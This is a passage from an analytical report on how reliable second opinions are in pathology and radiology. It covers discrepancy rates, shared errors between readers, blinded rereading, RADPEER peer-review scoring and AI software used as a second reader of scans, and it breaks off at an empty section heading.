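The treating hospital normally acts on the second diagnosis, so some hospitals have a colleague check it when it differs from the first. In Kolkata, another pathologist in the same department checked every major discrepancy. In Valencia, a second in-house specialist checked every case in which the first reviewer disagreed with the outside report. These checks catch slips, but they are less likely to catch mistakes that come from the department's own habits, which the colleague probably shares. The pathologist Kaplan (2012) describes the literature as dozens of studies in which referral centres look at "us versus them", and in nearly all of them the referral centre also decides which diagnosis is right.

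Later evidence about the patient is a better test of which diagnosis was right. *Diagnostic discrepancies in mandatory slide review of extradepartmental head and neck cases* (Mehrad, Chernock and colleagues, 2015) compared the outside and in-house reports for 500 consecutive patients at a large academic centre and found 20 major discrepancies (4%). Seven of the 20 concerned whether abnormal tissue had become invasive cancer. Informative follow-up material was available for 11 of the 20 patients, and it supported the second opinion in all 11.

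This is good evidence that the specialists were usually right when they disagreed with the outside pathologist, but 11 cases are too few to show precisely how often. Specialists who were right in only 80% of major discrepancies would still be right in all 11 cases about 9% of the time. The other nine patients may also have differed from the 11. If the specialists were wrong about all nine, which is unlikely, they would have been right in 55% of the 20 cases.

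Some kinds of changed diagnosis are easier to confirm than others. Of the 20 discrepancies, 12 changed from benign to malignant and one from malignant to benign. Surgery can confirm a change to malignant if the tumour removed is plainly cancer. A change to benign is harder to confirm, because the biopsy may have removed all of a small cancer, or the cancer may not have grown yet.

This follow-up did not test the 480 cases without a major discrepancy. If both pathologists had missed the same cancer in ten of them, the outside reports would have contained about 50% more serious mistakes, but the major discrepancy rate would still have been 4% and the second opinion would still have had a perfect record.

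Second readers look less reliable when the first laboratory judges the discrepancies. In *Ensuring Diagnostic Integrity*, Patel, Bernacki and Zhang (2025) appear to have studied cases that their own department diagnosed first and outside institutions then reviewed. They counted 13 discrepancies among 1,038 cases from 2023 and 2024, which is 1.3%, although their abstract gives 1.6%. The department then re-examined the 13 cases, amended seven diagnoses and left six unchanged. The numbers are very small and the cases differ from those of Mehrad and colleagues, but a hospital that judges its own discrepancies has a clear reason to favour its own reading, whether that was the first or the second.

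### Blinded readings of difficult biopsies

Researchers can remove the influence of the first report by giving the same slides to many pathologists and comparing their answers with a reference diagnosis. Joann Elmore and colleagues did this with breast biopsies in 2015. The pathologists matched the reference for 96% of invasive cancers but only 48% of benign lesions with atypia, according to *Progress in Medicine* (2015). (Atypia means that cells look abnormal without amounting to cancer.)

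The reference diagnoses also came from reading slides. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation* describes how three experienced pathologists produced such a reference for 240 breast biopsies. They read every slide independently, then met several times to agree on a diagnosis for each. Unlike the follow-up in the head and neck series, their process added no new information about the patients, so the 48% measures agreement with three experts.

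Pathologists also often change their own diagnoses of atypia when they reread a slide. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites an experiment in which pathologists reread breast biopsies they had diagnosed months before. They gave the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of ductal carcinomas in situ (cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts) and 53% of lesions with atypia. Atypia shades into normal tissue at one end and cancer at the other, and pathologists have to decide where to draw the boundaries. Lack of expertise cannot explain the figure for atypia, since the same pathologists made both diagnoses.

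In 2017 Elmore and colleagues published a similar study of 240 skin biopsies, ranging from ordinary moles to melanomas. Again, an expert consensus supplied the reference. Dintzis and colleagues give the results:

| Reference diagnosis | Readings that matched it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary or mildly atypical mole | 92% |
| Moderately atypical mole | 25% |
| Severely atypical mole or melanoma in situ | 40% |
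| Early invasive melanoma (stage pT1a) | 43% |
| More advanced invasive melanoma | 72% |

Most biopsies in ordinary practice are of harmless moles, so these percentages do not describe it. Elmore and colleagues estimated that an expert panel would confirm 82.8% of all such diagnoses in the United States. The panel would judge that the first pathologist overstated the disease in 8.0% of cases and understated it in 9.2%.

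In 2019 Piepkorn and colleagues used 240 of these lesions, with a deliberately high share of difficult ones, to test whether second opinions would help. A single pathologist disagreed with the reference 47.9% of the time. Getting a second opinion on every biopsy lowered this only to 44.8%. Second opinions halved the rate of overstated diagnoses, from 6.3% to 3.1%, but the rate of understated ones barely changed, from 41.6% to 41.7%.

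Shared errors would produce this result. If most pathologists see a mild abnormality where the panel saw a severe one, the second pathologist will usually give the same answer as the first. The other figures fit that explanation. Two pathologists gave the same diagnosis 54.8% of the time on average, but each matched the panel only 52.1% of the time. They could both have matched the panel at most 52.1% of the time, so they must sometimes have agreed on a diagnosis that differed from the panel's.

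But the panel may have used a lower threshold for serious diagnoses than most practising pathologists do. If so, the "understated" diagnoses reflect that difference, and the experts might be overstating the danger. More readings of the same slides cannot show which explanation is right. That would require evidence of how the lesions behaved, and surgeons remove most suspicious lesions before their behaviour can be observed.

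Proficiency tests use a target diagnosis in much the same way. *Review of diagnostic error in anatomical pathology*, by Peck and colleagues, examined an Australian programme that sends test cases to pathologists and compares their answers with the target. Average rates of major disagreement ranged from 3% to 9%, depending on the type of specimen, but some individual cases had much higher rates. Dintzis and colleagues list a case of diffuse adenocarcinoma with *Helicobacter* gastritis, an infection of the stomach lining, for which the rate was 73%. If two of those pathologists, picked at random, had read that case for a patient, both would have been seriously wrong about 53% of the time, so a second review would often have confirmed the mistake.

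### Second review inside one department

Pathologists also review each other's cases within the same hospital. A department may require a second reading of certain cases, such as all malignancies or all first breast biopsies, or pick cases at random. In a survey of American laboratories, a second pathologist reviewed 6.6% of cases before the report went out.

Discrepancy rates are much lower when both pathologists work at the same institution. In the College's figures, the median rate of major discrepancies was 1.2% for reviews within an institution and 7.4% for reviews of another institution's cases. Case mix explains some of the difference, because patients referred to a cancer hospital are more likely to have rare or difficult tumours. Colleagues also use the same stains, follow the same criteria and have to go on working together. Solivas and colleagues reported in 2024 that a second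 pathologist from the same group disagreed in 3.1% of 5,377 cases. They thought the low rate might reflect good diagnosis or peer pressure to agree.

Evidence from outside pathology indirectly supports the second explanation. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer doctors. Doctors giving second opinions avoided reporting minor discrepancies to protect their relationship with the referring doctor. Pathologists who work together have at least as much reason to leave minor discrepancies unreported.

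Regular discussion can also lower the discrepancy rate. When one group of American pathologists reviewed cervical biopsies at a weekly conference, major discrepancies fell from 6% in the first month of 2014 to 2% in the last month of 2015. As with the radiologists who settled doubtful films by talking, their diagnoses could have become better or just more uniform.

#### Random and targeted review

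The discrepancy rate depends heavily on which cases a department chooses to review. Stephen Raab and colleagues compared two ways of selecting them at one institution, and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Focused review is more effective than random review in discovering errors* summarises the results. Over five years, pathologists reread 7,444 randomly selected cases, about 3.5% of the total. They then reread 380 consecutive cases from five subspecialties known for difficult diagnoses.

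| | Random review | Targeted review |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reread | 7,444 | 380 |
| All discrepancies | 195 (2.6%) | 50 (13.2%) |
| Major discrepancies | 27 (0.36%) | 12 (3.2%) |
| Cases reread per major discrepancy | 276 | 32 |

Raab and colleagues called these discrepancies errors. Targeted review took about a ninth as much work as random review to find each major discrepancy, so it is the better way to catch mistakes, but random review gives a better estimate of the department's overall discrepancy rate. The department found 27 major discrepancies in the 3.5% sample. If that sample was typical, rereading every case would have found about 770 over the five years.

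Renshaw and Gould tried to work out which cases a department should reread, using its record of amended reports (reports that pathologists corrected after releasing them). Rereading every case with a nondiagnostic, atypical or suspicious result would have caught 14% of the amendments by reviewing 4% of cases. Rereading all breast, gynaecological and endocrine cases, together with non-gynaecological cytology, would have caught 88% by reviewing 26.9% of cases. However, amended reports record only the mistakes that someone has already noticed, so the calculation is biased towards the kinds of case that people were already checking.

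#### Review before and after the report goes out

*Prospective peer review in surgical pathology* (Lind and colleagues, 1995) describes a six-month study in which a second pathologist read all 2,694 diagnostic biopsies before the final report went out. The pathologists disagreed at a rate of 14.1%, about the same as the 13.0% in an ordinary retrospective review, according to the College's slides. The timing matters because a correction made before release can reach the doctor in time.

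Review before release also leaves no amended report. *Best Practices for Error Reduction in Anatomic Pathology* (Novis, Raab and Yoon, 2023) describes a private practice where amended reports fell from 6 to 1.2 per 10,000 when two pathologists checked every case before release. The second pathologist prompted a change in 2% to 5% of reports, and even the lower figure is more than 30 times the old amendment rate. Many of the changes were presumably small, since the pathologists also checked grammar and readability, but a department that counts only amendments misses nearly all of what a second reader would change.

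A recent British audit has this problem. In *An Analysis of Diagnostic Discrepancies in the Pathology Departments*, Salem, Abdulvahab and colleagues (2025) examined the joint pathology service of Wigan and Salford from April 2022 to March 2024. They took their cases from the minutes of discrepancy meetings. The meetings had confirmed 26 discrepancies, and the service had handled 38,824 specimens, giving a rate of about 0.07%. They concluded that the rate was within acceptable limits.

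Nobody reread most of those specimens. Pathologists found 12 of the 26 discrepancies when reviewing slides for a multidisciplinary meeting, where specialists plan a patient's treatment together, and another 11 when a pathologist became suspicious during diagnosis or compared the case with related findings. Only two came from internal audits. If random review had found discrepancies at the rate Raab and colleagues reported, there would have been about 1,000, including about 140 major ones. The two institutions may differ, but probably not by that much. The College's slides suggest that a group finding fewer than one discrepancy per 1,000 cases may have an insensitive review process, and Wigan and Salford were below that rate.

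### The cost of reading everything twice

The usual objection to compulsory review is that it takes a lot of specialists' time and changes very few diagnoses. Pathologists reread 72 cases for each changed diagnosis at Johns Hopkins, and 101 for each change in a patient's management in Wisconsin. Review can also delay treatment. *Mandatory second opinion of pathologic slides* points out that insurers may refuse to pay for it.

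Kronz and colleagues reply that a small percentage can still have an enormous human and financial effect. One patient in 72 is a lot when a wrong diagnosis can mean removing a healthy organ or leaving a cancer untreated. *Clinical and financial implications of second-opinion surgical pathology review* (Johnson, Samulski and O'Connor, 2021) concludes that second opinions could also lower the cost of later treatment. The study covered 740 patients whom eight affiliated hospitals had referred to one cancer centre, and Physician's Weekly reports discrepancies in 104 of them.

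The objection about delay is weaker, at least for referred patients. In Valencia, the median time to a second opinion was four days. The bigger problem there was that some reviews came too late, as eight of the 18 women with major discrepancies had already finished treatment when the second pathologist changed the diagnosis.

Novis and colleagues question the claim that most discrepancies are harmless, asking who decides that and after how long a follow-up. They also report that double-checking every case saved time in their practice, partly because doctors stopped interrupting to ask for another look. The practice had standard templates and a culture of shared responsibility, so a department without them might not save as much time.

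The compromise is to review only the cases where a second opinion is most likely to matter. Farooq and colleagues favour review whenever the result could change a patient's management, for example before major surgery. A hospital could go further and skip the organs that produce few discrepancies, but it is hard to know which organs those are. At Johns Hopkins, no endocrine diagnosis changed, while in Wisconsin, needle samples of the thyroid, an endocrine gland, had the highest discrepancy rate of any type of specimen, at 15.3%. These results do not contradict each other, because needle samples contain loose cells instead of whole tissue and are harder to read, and Farooq and colleagues used a broader definition of discrepancy. But a hospital that skipped endocrine cases because of the Johns Hopkins result could stop checking the specimens with the most discrepancies. To find out which organs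 it could skip, it would have to keep rereading a random sample of the cases it no longer routinely reviewed.

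## Double reading of scans in hospital practice

Outside screening programmes, some hospitals have a second radiologist check scans before the report becomes final. In a Norwegian survey that Geijer and Geijer cite, radiologists double-read about a third of all examinations. Referral hospitals also reread the scans that new patients bring with them, and their pathologists reread the slides. Geijer and Geijer collected 46 studies of double reading outside screening, in which the rate of significant discrepancies ranged from 0.4% to 22%.

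### Why the rates differ so much

Specialists did the second reading at both ends of that range. At the low end, neuroradiologists, who specialise in scans of the brain and spine, reread 1,081 emergency head CTs and found four clinically significant errors. At the high end, specialists at a children's hospital reread 773 scans, mostly from patients too ill or badly injured for their first hospital to treat. Eight studies from the review show how much else varied:

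| Scans | Second reader | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,081 emergency head CTs | Neuroradiologist | Clinically significant errors | 0.4% |
| 1,000 brain and spine scans from one university hospital | Neuroradiologist in the same division | Clinically significant discrepancies | 2.0% |
| 11,222 randomly chosen CT, MRI and ultrasound scans | Group of colleagues | Report should change | 2.7% |
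| 3,865 X-rays of children's limbs | Blinded paediatric radiologist | Any miss or overcall | 2.7% |
| 11,094 examinations of many kinds | Quality-control team | Disagreements | 4.4% |
| 4,534 brain and spine scans from other hospitals | Neuroradiologist | Clinically important differences | 7.7% |
| 1,071 abdominal CTs picked by the first reader | Another consultant | Clinically important changes | 14% |
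| 773 children's scans from other hospitals | Paediatric specialist | Major disagreements | 22% |

The discrepancy rate for limb X-rays was only 2.7%, even though a blinded specialist counted every miss and overcall, which should produce a high rate. Limb X-rays are simpler than CT scans, and a second specialist ruled on the differences, which probably removed some of the first specialist's mistakes.

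A discrepancy rate can vary more than tenfold depending on what the study counts as a discrepancy. In one American hospital, second readers disagreed with 30% of 512 CT reports on injured patients but changed the care of only 2.3% of the patients. The upper limit of 22% in Geijer and Geijer's review also depends on what counts as significant. The review's table includes a study of head and neck cancer in which the second reading changed the cancer's stage in 34% of 136 patients. Geijer and Geijer did not calculate an overall average, partly because the definitions varied widely.

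The second reader's speciality also matters. Bell and Patel compared two groups of radiologists who checked after-hours body CTs at the same institution. Those who worked mainly in abdominal imaging found major discrepancies in 4.4% of 742 scans, compared with 2.0% of 561 for those who did abdominal imaging only part of the time. If the two groups checked similar scans, greater specialisation roughly doubled the rate of major discrepancies found.

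Blinding the second reader to the first report also affects the discrepancy rate. Guérin, Jamali and colleagues (2015), in *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, cite a meta-analysis of CT studies in which the major discrepancy rate was 2.0% when the second reader knew the first report and 12.1% when the second reader did not. The blinded figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 29.4%, and the blinded studies may also have differed from the unblinded ones in other ways.

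### Rereading colleagues' scans

Siegle and colleagues (1998) reported one of the two largest samples in the table. Quality-control radiologists double-read 11,094 examinations, including CT, nuclear medicine and ultrasound, from six departments in a group of community hospitals. They disagreed with the first reading in 4.4% of cases on average, which Siegle and colleagues noted was lower than earlier studies had found.

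Guérin and colleagues list this result among the sources for a 3% to 6% "error rate" in general radiology, although the result is a rate of disagreement. Brady cites an estimate of 40 million errors a year worldwide, which applies a 4% error rate to a billion scans. If the 4% is a discrepancy rate, the true number of errors could be much lower or several times higher.

Lauritzen and colleagues found a much higher rate in Norway, where the first radiologist chose which abdominal CTs to send to a colleague. They compared the preliminary and final reports for 1,071 scans and asked gastrointestinal surgeons to grade the changes. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Can double reading ever be viable in daily practice?* (2016), the second reader changed the clinical content of 399 reports (37%), and the surgeons considered 146 of these changes (14% of all scans) important.

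Of those 146, 108 affected only follow-up or further tests. Another 35 affected diagnosis or treatment, and three required immediate action: a blocked intestine and two leaks where surgeons had joined sections of bowel. For one of the leaks, the preliminary report had described a normal result after surgery. If only changes to diagnosis or treatment count as major discrepancies, the rate falls from 14% to 3.5%.

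The changes made the findings more serious in 118 of the 146 reports and less serious in 11. This suggests the first radiologists missed findings more often than they overcalled them, but the surgeons graded each change's importance, not its correctness. Lauritzen thinks most of the 108 follow-up changes came from differences in judgement. He told AuntMinnieEurope that chance may therefore play a larger part in patients' follow-up than doctors like to think.

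The discrepancy rate was lower still when specialists in the same division checked each other's work. *Quality Control in Neuroradiology* (Babiarz and Yousem, 2012) describes 17 months in which university neuroradiologists rechecked 1,000 of their division's brain and spine scans. They agreed fully with 87.6% of the reports and recorded clinically significant discrepancies in 2.0%. Rates for the 18 individual neuroradiologists ranged from 0% to 7.7%, but each had only about 56 scans rechecked on average, so four discrepancies would be enough to put someone near the top of that range.

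Guérin and colleagues suspected that such low rates came from showing the second reader the first report. At a Montreal hospital, they put 119 outpatient head CTs back into the next day's work, so that a second neuroradiologist would read each one as a new case. The neuroradiologists knew about the study but could not tell which scans belonged to it, and those scans made up less than 1% of their work.

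The two readers almost always agreed on whether a scan showed anything relevant, with a kappa of 0.86. But in 15.1% of cases, one report left out a relevant finding that the other included, or the two contradicted each other, for instance about whether a tumour had grown. In another 9.2%, both reports mentioned the finding but differed on its location or severity. Guérin and colleagues had expected a discrepancy rate of around 5%.

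The Montreal study attributes most of the gap between its 15.1% discrepancy rate and Babiarz and Yousem's 2.0% to blinding. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 15.1% includes discrepancies of any importance, most of which had little effect on the patient's care. Counting differences of every size, the rates were 12.4% in the unblinded study and at least 24.4% in the blinded one. Blinding may therefore have doubled the rate, although some of the difference could also come from the Montreal patients, nearly a third of whom came from a brain cancer clinic.

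### Rereading scans from other hospitals

Discrepancies are more common when the first report comes from another hospital. *Second image interpretations change patient management* (Yee, 2018) describes a meta-analysis by Rosenkrantz and colleagues of 29 studies and 12,676 second readings. Of these readings, 32.2% differed from the first and 18.6% changed the patient's management. The discrepancy rate was 19.7% for trauma scans and 43.8% for body scans.

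The 22% at the top of Geijer and Geijer's range comes from *Second Opinion Interpretations by Specialty Radiologists at a Pediatric Hospital* (Eakins, Ellis and colleagues, 2012). The study covered 773 scans that children had brought to a hospital in Nashville and their treating doctors wanted reread. A paediatric radiologist and a neuroradiologist compared the old and new reports and judged whether each difference could alter care or prognosis. They found major disagreements in 12.6% of brain, head and neck scans and about 32% of CT and MRI scans of the rest of the body.

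Besides finding things that the first readers had missed, the specialists disagreed about 31 of the 64 abdominal CTs on which outside radiologists had diagnosed appendicitis in children without injuries. They also disagreed with the reports on 17 of the 29 scans read as normal. Eakins and colleagues acknowledge that the disagreement rates might have been lower if the hospital had reread every transferred child's scans, instead of only those for which a doctor requested it.

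To find out who was right, the researchers took 100 of the major disagreements at random and looked for later evidence, such as tissue samples, further scans or the course of the illness. They found it for 96. The specialist was right in 83, the outside radiologist in nine and neither in four. The paper's headline figure, that the specialist's second reading was more accurate in 90.2% of cases, excludes the four in which both were wrong. Including them lowers the figure to 86.5%.

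In those four cases, the two reports were wrong in different ways. Any shared errors would be among the 450 agreements, which Eakins and colleagues did not check against later evidence.

Studies of adults also favour the second reader. *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management* reports that rereading changed the stage of head and neck cancers in 56% of cases, and that pathology confirmed the second opinion in 93% of the surgical cases. Staging depends on many fine distinctions, such as whether a tumour has reached a nearby structure, so readers can easily differ. The patients who had surgery are not typical, since the second reading may have helped decide who had surgery.

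Few studies check the second reading as carefully as the first. In a study of 398 outside abdominal scans, the first reports had discrepancies of medium or high clinical impact in 12.5% of cases, while the specialist's second readings had medium-impact discrepancies in 2%. In a French study of 177 injured patients, the second reader found injuries that the first had missed in 85 patients but also missed injuries in 14.

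#### Outside and in-house neuroradiology

Zan and colleagues (2010) had neuroradiologists reread 4,534 brain and spine scans from other hospitals and found clinically important differences in 7.7%. *Specialized second-opinion radiology review of PET/CT examinations* reports that about two-thirds of these differences concerned whether an abnormality was present. When there was a reference standard, the second reading was more accurate in 84% of cases. If that rate held for all the differences, the second readers corrected clinically important errors in about 6.5% of scans.

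This is nearly four times the 2.0% that Babiarz and Yousem found. Yousem worked on both studies, so the second readers were probably similar, and the samples are too large for chance to explain the gap. But the two studies differed in several ways:

| | Outside scans | In-house scans |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | Radiologist elsewhere, often perhaps a generalist | Neuroradiologist in the same division |
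| Patients | Came to a specialist hospital for care | Had a follow-up scan at the same hospital |
| Extra evidence for the second reader | The specialist hospital's own records and tests | The follow-up scan |
| Images | Other hospitals' equipment and settings | The division's usual equipment and settings |
| Purpose | A new report to guide treatment | A score for an old report |
| Relationship | Usually strangers | Colleagues |
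| What counted | Clinically important differences | The top two grades on a five-point scale |

Most of these would make the rate higher for outside scans. Patients who need a specialist hospital tend to have more complicated disease. Outside images can also be poor. A Dutch team rereading scans for pancreatic and bile duct cancer judged 30% of the CTs and 48% of the ultrasounds inadequate. A radiologist writing a new report also has more reason to look carefully than one grading an old report, and less reason to spare the first reader's feelings. The follow-up scan would have the opposite effect, since it could reveal something on the earlier scan that would otherwise be missed.

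Specialist knowledge probably explains part of the gap, but the evidence is mixed. Applied Radiology's *Discrepancies Found Among 5.9 Million Radiological Examinations* describes a study of a company that reads scans remotely for community hospitals. Discrepancy rates were higher for advanced examinations, but no higher when radiologists read scans outside their specialist training. *Discrepancies between primary and secondary interpretations of pediatric nuclear medicine imaging examinations* examines 60 first readings that specialists later meaningfully changed. More than half of the first readers with a known speciality were nuclear medicine specialists, so specialist training does not prevent these discrepancies. Specialists may still err less often than generalists, because they may also have read most of the scans.

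Colleagues may also make more of the same errors, which alone could in principle produce the whole gap. If every reader erred on 5% of scans and each question had a yes-or-no answer, an error correlation of 0.19 would give a discrepancy rate of 7.7%, while a correlation of 0.79 would give 2.0%. Such a large difference in correlation is unlikely, but even a smaller one would make the in-house readers look better than they were.

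### The cost in specialists' time

Consultant radiologists in Norway spent an estimated 20% to 25% of their working hours rereading about a third of examinations. They could have spent that time on patients waiting for a first reading, and much of it went on scans where a second reading rarely helps. At the rates above, radiologists would have to reread about 270 emergency head CTs to find one clinically significant error, whereas rereading 28 of the Norwegian abdominal CTs would lead to one change in diagnosis or treatment.

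A second reader can also add false alarms. In a British study of CT scans of the colon in 186 patients, double reading found 12 cancers instead of 11 but raised false positives from five to ten. Finding one more cancer may well justify five unnecessary investigations, but a discrepancy rate would count all six differences as the first reader's errors.

Geijer and Geijer suggest having the right specialist read the scan in the first place. Small hospitals could send their scans to specialists elsewhere through a shared network, which would cost less than paying two people to read everything. The suggestion rests largely on studies in which specialists changed many reports, but they warn that the specialists' own readings were often also the standard for judging which report was correct. The results from remote reading are another reason for caution.

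They also propose reserving double reading for high-risk examinations. Agrawal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after two radiologists read each of 3,779 emergency cases in parallel and disagreed on 3.8%. Abdominal CT and MRI of the head and spine were the most common sources of error. Lauritzen suggests starting with urgent examinations, which had more important changes in his study. Scans of badly injured patients could also be double read, because they contain hundreds of images and radiologists often read them under pressure.

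Letting the first radiologist choose which scans need a second reading is less reliable. It works for doubtful findings, but Brady attributes 60% to 80% of radiologists' errors to abnormalities they did not notice. A radiologist who misses a tumour has no particular reason to ask for help. Norway's system also produced little information about where errors occur, because fewer than a tenth of departments recorded their discrepancies.

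The argument over rereading scans done elsewhere is mainly about payment. Eakins and colleagues say that these second readings are a substantial and largely unfunded burden on referral hospitals, and they and Rosenkrantz's team want insurers to recognise the value of the work. Specialist radiologists have a financial interest in that conclusion, but rereading can also spare a child a repeat scan and another dose of radiation.

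### Software as the second reader

If radiologists' time is the main cost, software might do the second reading more cheaply, and it might miss different things than a radiologist would. In a 2005 study by Rubin and colleagues, single radiologists found 50% of the small nodules on 20 lung CTs. Pairs would have found 75% if their errors were independent, but they found only 63%, which implies an error correlation of about 0.48. One radiologist with detection software found 76% to 85%, but the software had helped to produce the reference list of nodules, which probably inflated those figures.

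More recent systems check reports that radiologists have already signed. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, tested a commercial system from Oxipit on 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. One program looked for abnormalities on the image, another extracted the findings from the written report, and the system flagged cases where the first program found something the report did not mention.

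The system flagged 5,289 X-rays, or 21.1%. A radiologist employed by Oxipit reviewed them in under five hours, at about three seconds each, and kept 47. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of these as clinically relevant misses: 25 nodules or masses, six collapsed lungs and four areas of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. They rejected the other 12, mostly because the finding was not clearly there. The system produced about 150 flags for every confirmed miss, but checking them took the company radiologist only about eight minutes per miss.

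The 35 confirmed misses amount to 0.14% of the X-rays, but this is not the radiologists' overall miss rate, because the system could not reveal abnormalities that both the software and the radiologist had missed, or findings that the radiologist had reported but misinterpreted. Nobody checked the 5,242 flags that the company's radiologist dismissed, mostly at a glance and without earlier scans for comparison. One of the researchers was Oxipit's chief medical officer and another advised the company. By contrast, when Kaviani and colleagues tested AI on 2,407 chest X-rays reported as normal, radiologists judged that 11.3% contained clinically important missed findings. Topff and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their own stricter definition and inclusion of all reports.

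The number of flags people must check varies widely. Topff and colleagues describe a system by Cavallo and colleagues that looked only for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm on emergency CTs. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli* (2025) covers software that searched heart CTs for blood clots in the lungs. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026) compares software with reports on the presence, number, size and location of nodules.

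| Study | Scans | Discrepancies | Report found wanting | Discrepancies per faulty report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topff and colleagues | 25,104 | 5,289 | 35 | 151 |
| Cavallo and colleagues | 19,246 | 50 | 34 | 1.5 |
| Lung clots, 2025 | 1,534 | 17 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Lung nodules, 2026 | 650 | 546 | 2 | 273 |

Software that looks for one well-defined problem needs much less checking. The 2026 nodule study counted a difference in size or location as a discrepancy, so it is not surprising that 84% of scans had one. In the study of lung clots, the radiologists missed ten of the 22 clots that they or the software found. The software found all 12 that the radiologists reported, which suggests that it missed few, but those may have been easier to see.

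In the European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*, Topff describes double-reading software as a potential background safety net if developers can reduce the number of flags. Newer models can compare a report directly with the image. In a test described in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, a 2026 review, models given the chest X-ray found more errors in reports than models given only the text. The researchers had created the errors by adding or removing findings, so the test shows little about how well the models detect abnormalities faint enough for a radiologist to overlook.

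*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026) compares three AI systems with two radiologists in detecting bleeding in the brain on 3,902 emergency examinations. Whenever any of the five reported a haemorrhage, the case went to adjudication, which confirmed 176. The AI systems found 24 haemorrhages that the first radiologist had missed. The second radiologist caught 16 of these but missed the other eight, so a comparison of the two radiologists alone would have counted those eight as agreements. The 3,517 examinations that all five called negative did not go to adjudication, so any haemorrhage among them is missing from the total.

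## Peer-review scoring programmes and why they report so few errors

In many radiology departments, radiologists grade a sample of one another's past reports on a fixed scale. These peer-review scoring programmes usually report discrepancies in fewer than 4% of cases, and some report fewer than 1%. But when experienced radiologists reread abdominal CTs without seeing the first report, there was a major discrepancy between the two readings in more than a quarter of cases. The gap is partly due to the kinds of scan involved, but the way the programmes collect scores also lowers the reported rates.

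### How RADPEER works

The American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional body for radiologists in the United States, runs the best-known programme, RADPEER. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) reports that more than 10,000 radiologists, about a third of those in the country, had taken part by 2013.

RADPEER builds on the comparisons radiologists already make between a patient's new and earlier scans. When making one, the radiologist usually reads the earlier report and may form an opinion of the colleague's work. According to the American College of Radiology's *RADPEER*, scoring the earlier report counts as a peer-review event and requires no extra interpretation. The radiologist enters the score on a secure website, and the College compiles statistics for each radiologist and facility.

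In 2016 the College cut the original four-point scale to three points. The wording of the newer scores below follows the ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary*.

| Score | Original scale | 2016 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewer agrees with the report | Reviewer agrees with the report |
| 2 | Missed a diagnosis that radiologists would not usually make | An understandable miss |
| 3 | Missed a diagnosis that they should usually make | Missed something they should find most of the time |
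| 4 | Missed a diagnosis that they should almost always make | No longer used |

On the newer scale, the number indicates how excusable the mistake was. Each 2 or 3 also has a letter, "a" if the discrepancy is unlikely to be clinically significant and "b" if it is likely to be.

Suppose a man has a CT scan to follow up a kidney stone, and the radiologist notices a mass in his pancreas. On last year's scan, which a colleague reported as showing only the stone, there is a faint shadow in the same place. If the radiologist thinks most colleagues would have missed it, the score is 2b, and if most should have seen it, 3b. But a reviewer who thinks nobody could have been expected to notice the shadow without knowing where to look may well enter a 1. The two radiologists would then count as agreeing, even though one reported a normal pancreas and the other can see an abnormality on the same images.

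RADPEER gives hospitals a convenient way to meet the College's requirement that the imaging facilities it accredits have a system for reviewing their radiologists' work. Hospitals can also use the scores in the regular performance evaluations that accrediting bodies expect. For both purposes, a department needs to show that its radiologists are reviewing cases, which they can do without finding many discrepancies.

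### The rates that scoring programmes report

O'Keeffe et al. compared their results with earlier ones, including those of Borgstede et al., Jackson et al. and Swanson et al. On the original scale, scores of 2 to 4 count as discrepancies.

| Study | Scores of 2 to 4 | Scores of 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Borgstede and colleagues, 2004 | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Jackson and colleagues, 2009 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Swanson and colleagues, 2012 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
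| O’Keeffe and colleagues, 2013 | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The published range is often given as 2.9% to 4.4%, but the upper figure comes from Siegle and colleagues' 1998 study of community hospitals, which predates RADPEER. Without that study, the range for the earlier studies is 2.9% to 3.8%. Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts has reported a rate of about 1%.

The 0.7% comes from a pilot in outpatient clinics in Edmonton, Canada, between September 2009 and March 2010. Software randomly selected earlier examinations for ten radiologists to score. They completed 1,705 reviews and recorded 12 discrepancies, ten of them missed findings. The discrepancies scored 3 or 4 included reduced blood flow to part of the heart, which could be dangerous, and a stable calcified spot on a shoulder blade, which was probably harmless. O'Keeffe and colleagues call all such scores "clinically significant", but their scale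 measured only how obvious the finding was.

Case mix is one reason for the low rate. The pilot included no CT or MRI scans, on which radiologists disagree more often, and the reviewers recorded no discrepancies in the 385 mammogram reviews.

Scores also depend heavily on the reviewer. Borgstede and colleagues found that, within one institution, some radiologists never gave a score of 2 while others gave it in up to 7.3% of cases. Some reviewers may have had harder scans, but a radiologist with strict reviewers could easily look much worse than an equally good one with lenient reviewers.

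A recent Irish audit shows the same problem. Sonographers there, who perform ultrasound scans, write provisional reports that a radiologist must verify, except in obstetrics. For *Scanning the evidence*, Tyler, Waring and colleagues (2026) had radiologists grade 6,037 of these reports from 15 sonographers at different sites. The radiologists agreed completely with 94.3% and found minor discrepancies in 5.4% and potentially significant ones in 0.35%. They put none in the worst category, a definite discrepancy likely to harm the patient.

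The radiologist at one site agreed completely with all 400 reports, while the radiologist at another agreed completely with 347 of 400. Each site had its own sonographer and its own supporting radiologist, so the audit cannot show whether the first sonographer was more accurate or the first radiologist was less critical. Ten of the 21 potentially significant discrepancies came from a single site. Many of the 21 concerned how to interpret or follow up thyroid lumps, and in most of them the radiologist accepted the findings but wanted different further tests.

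Tyler and colleagues conclude that hospitals could safely drop the radiologist's check. The audit provides some support for this when the sonographer is experienced. But each site put forward only one sonographer, who needed a postgraduate qualification and at least three years' experience, so the result may not apply to other sonographers.

### Rereading abdominal CTs without the first report

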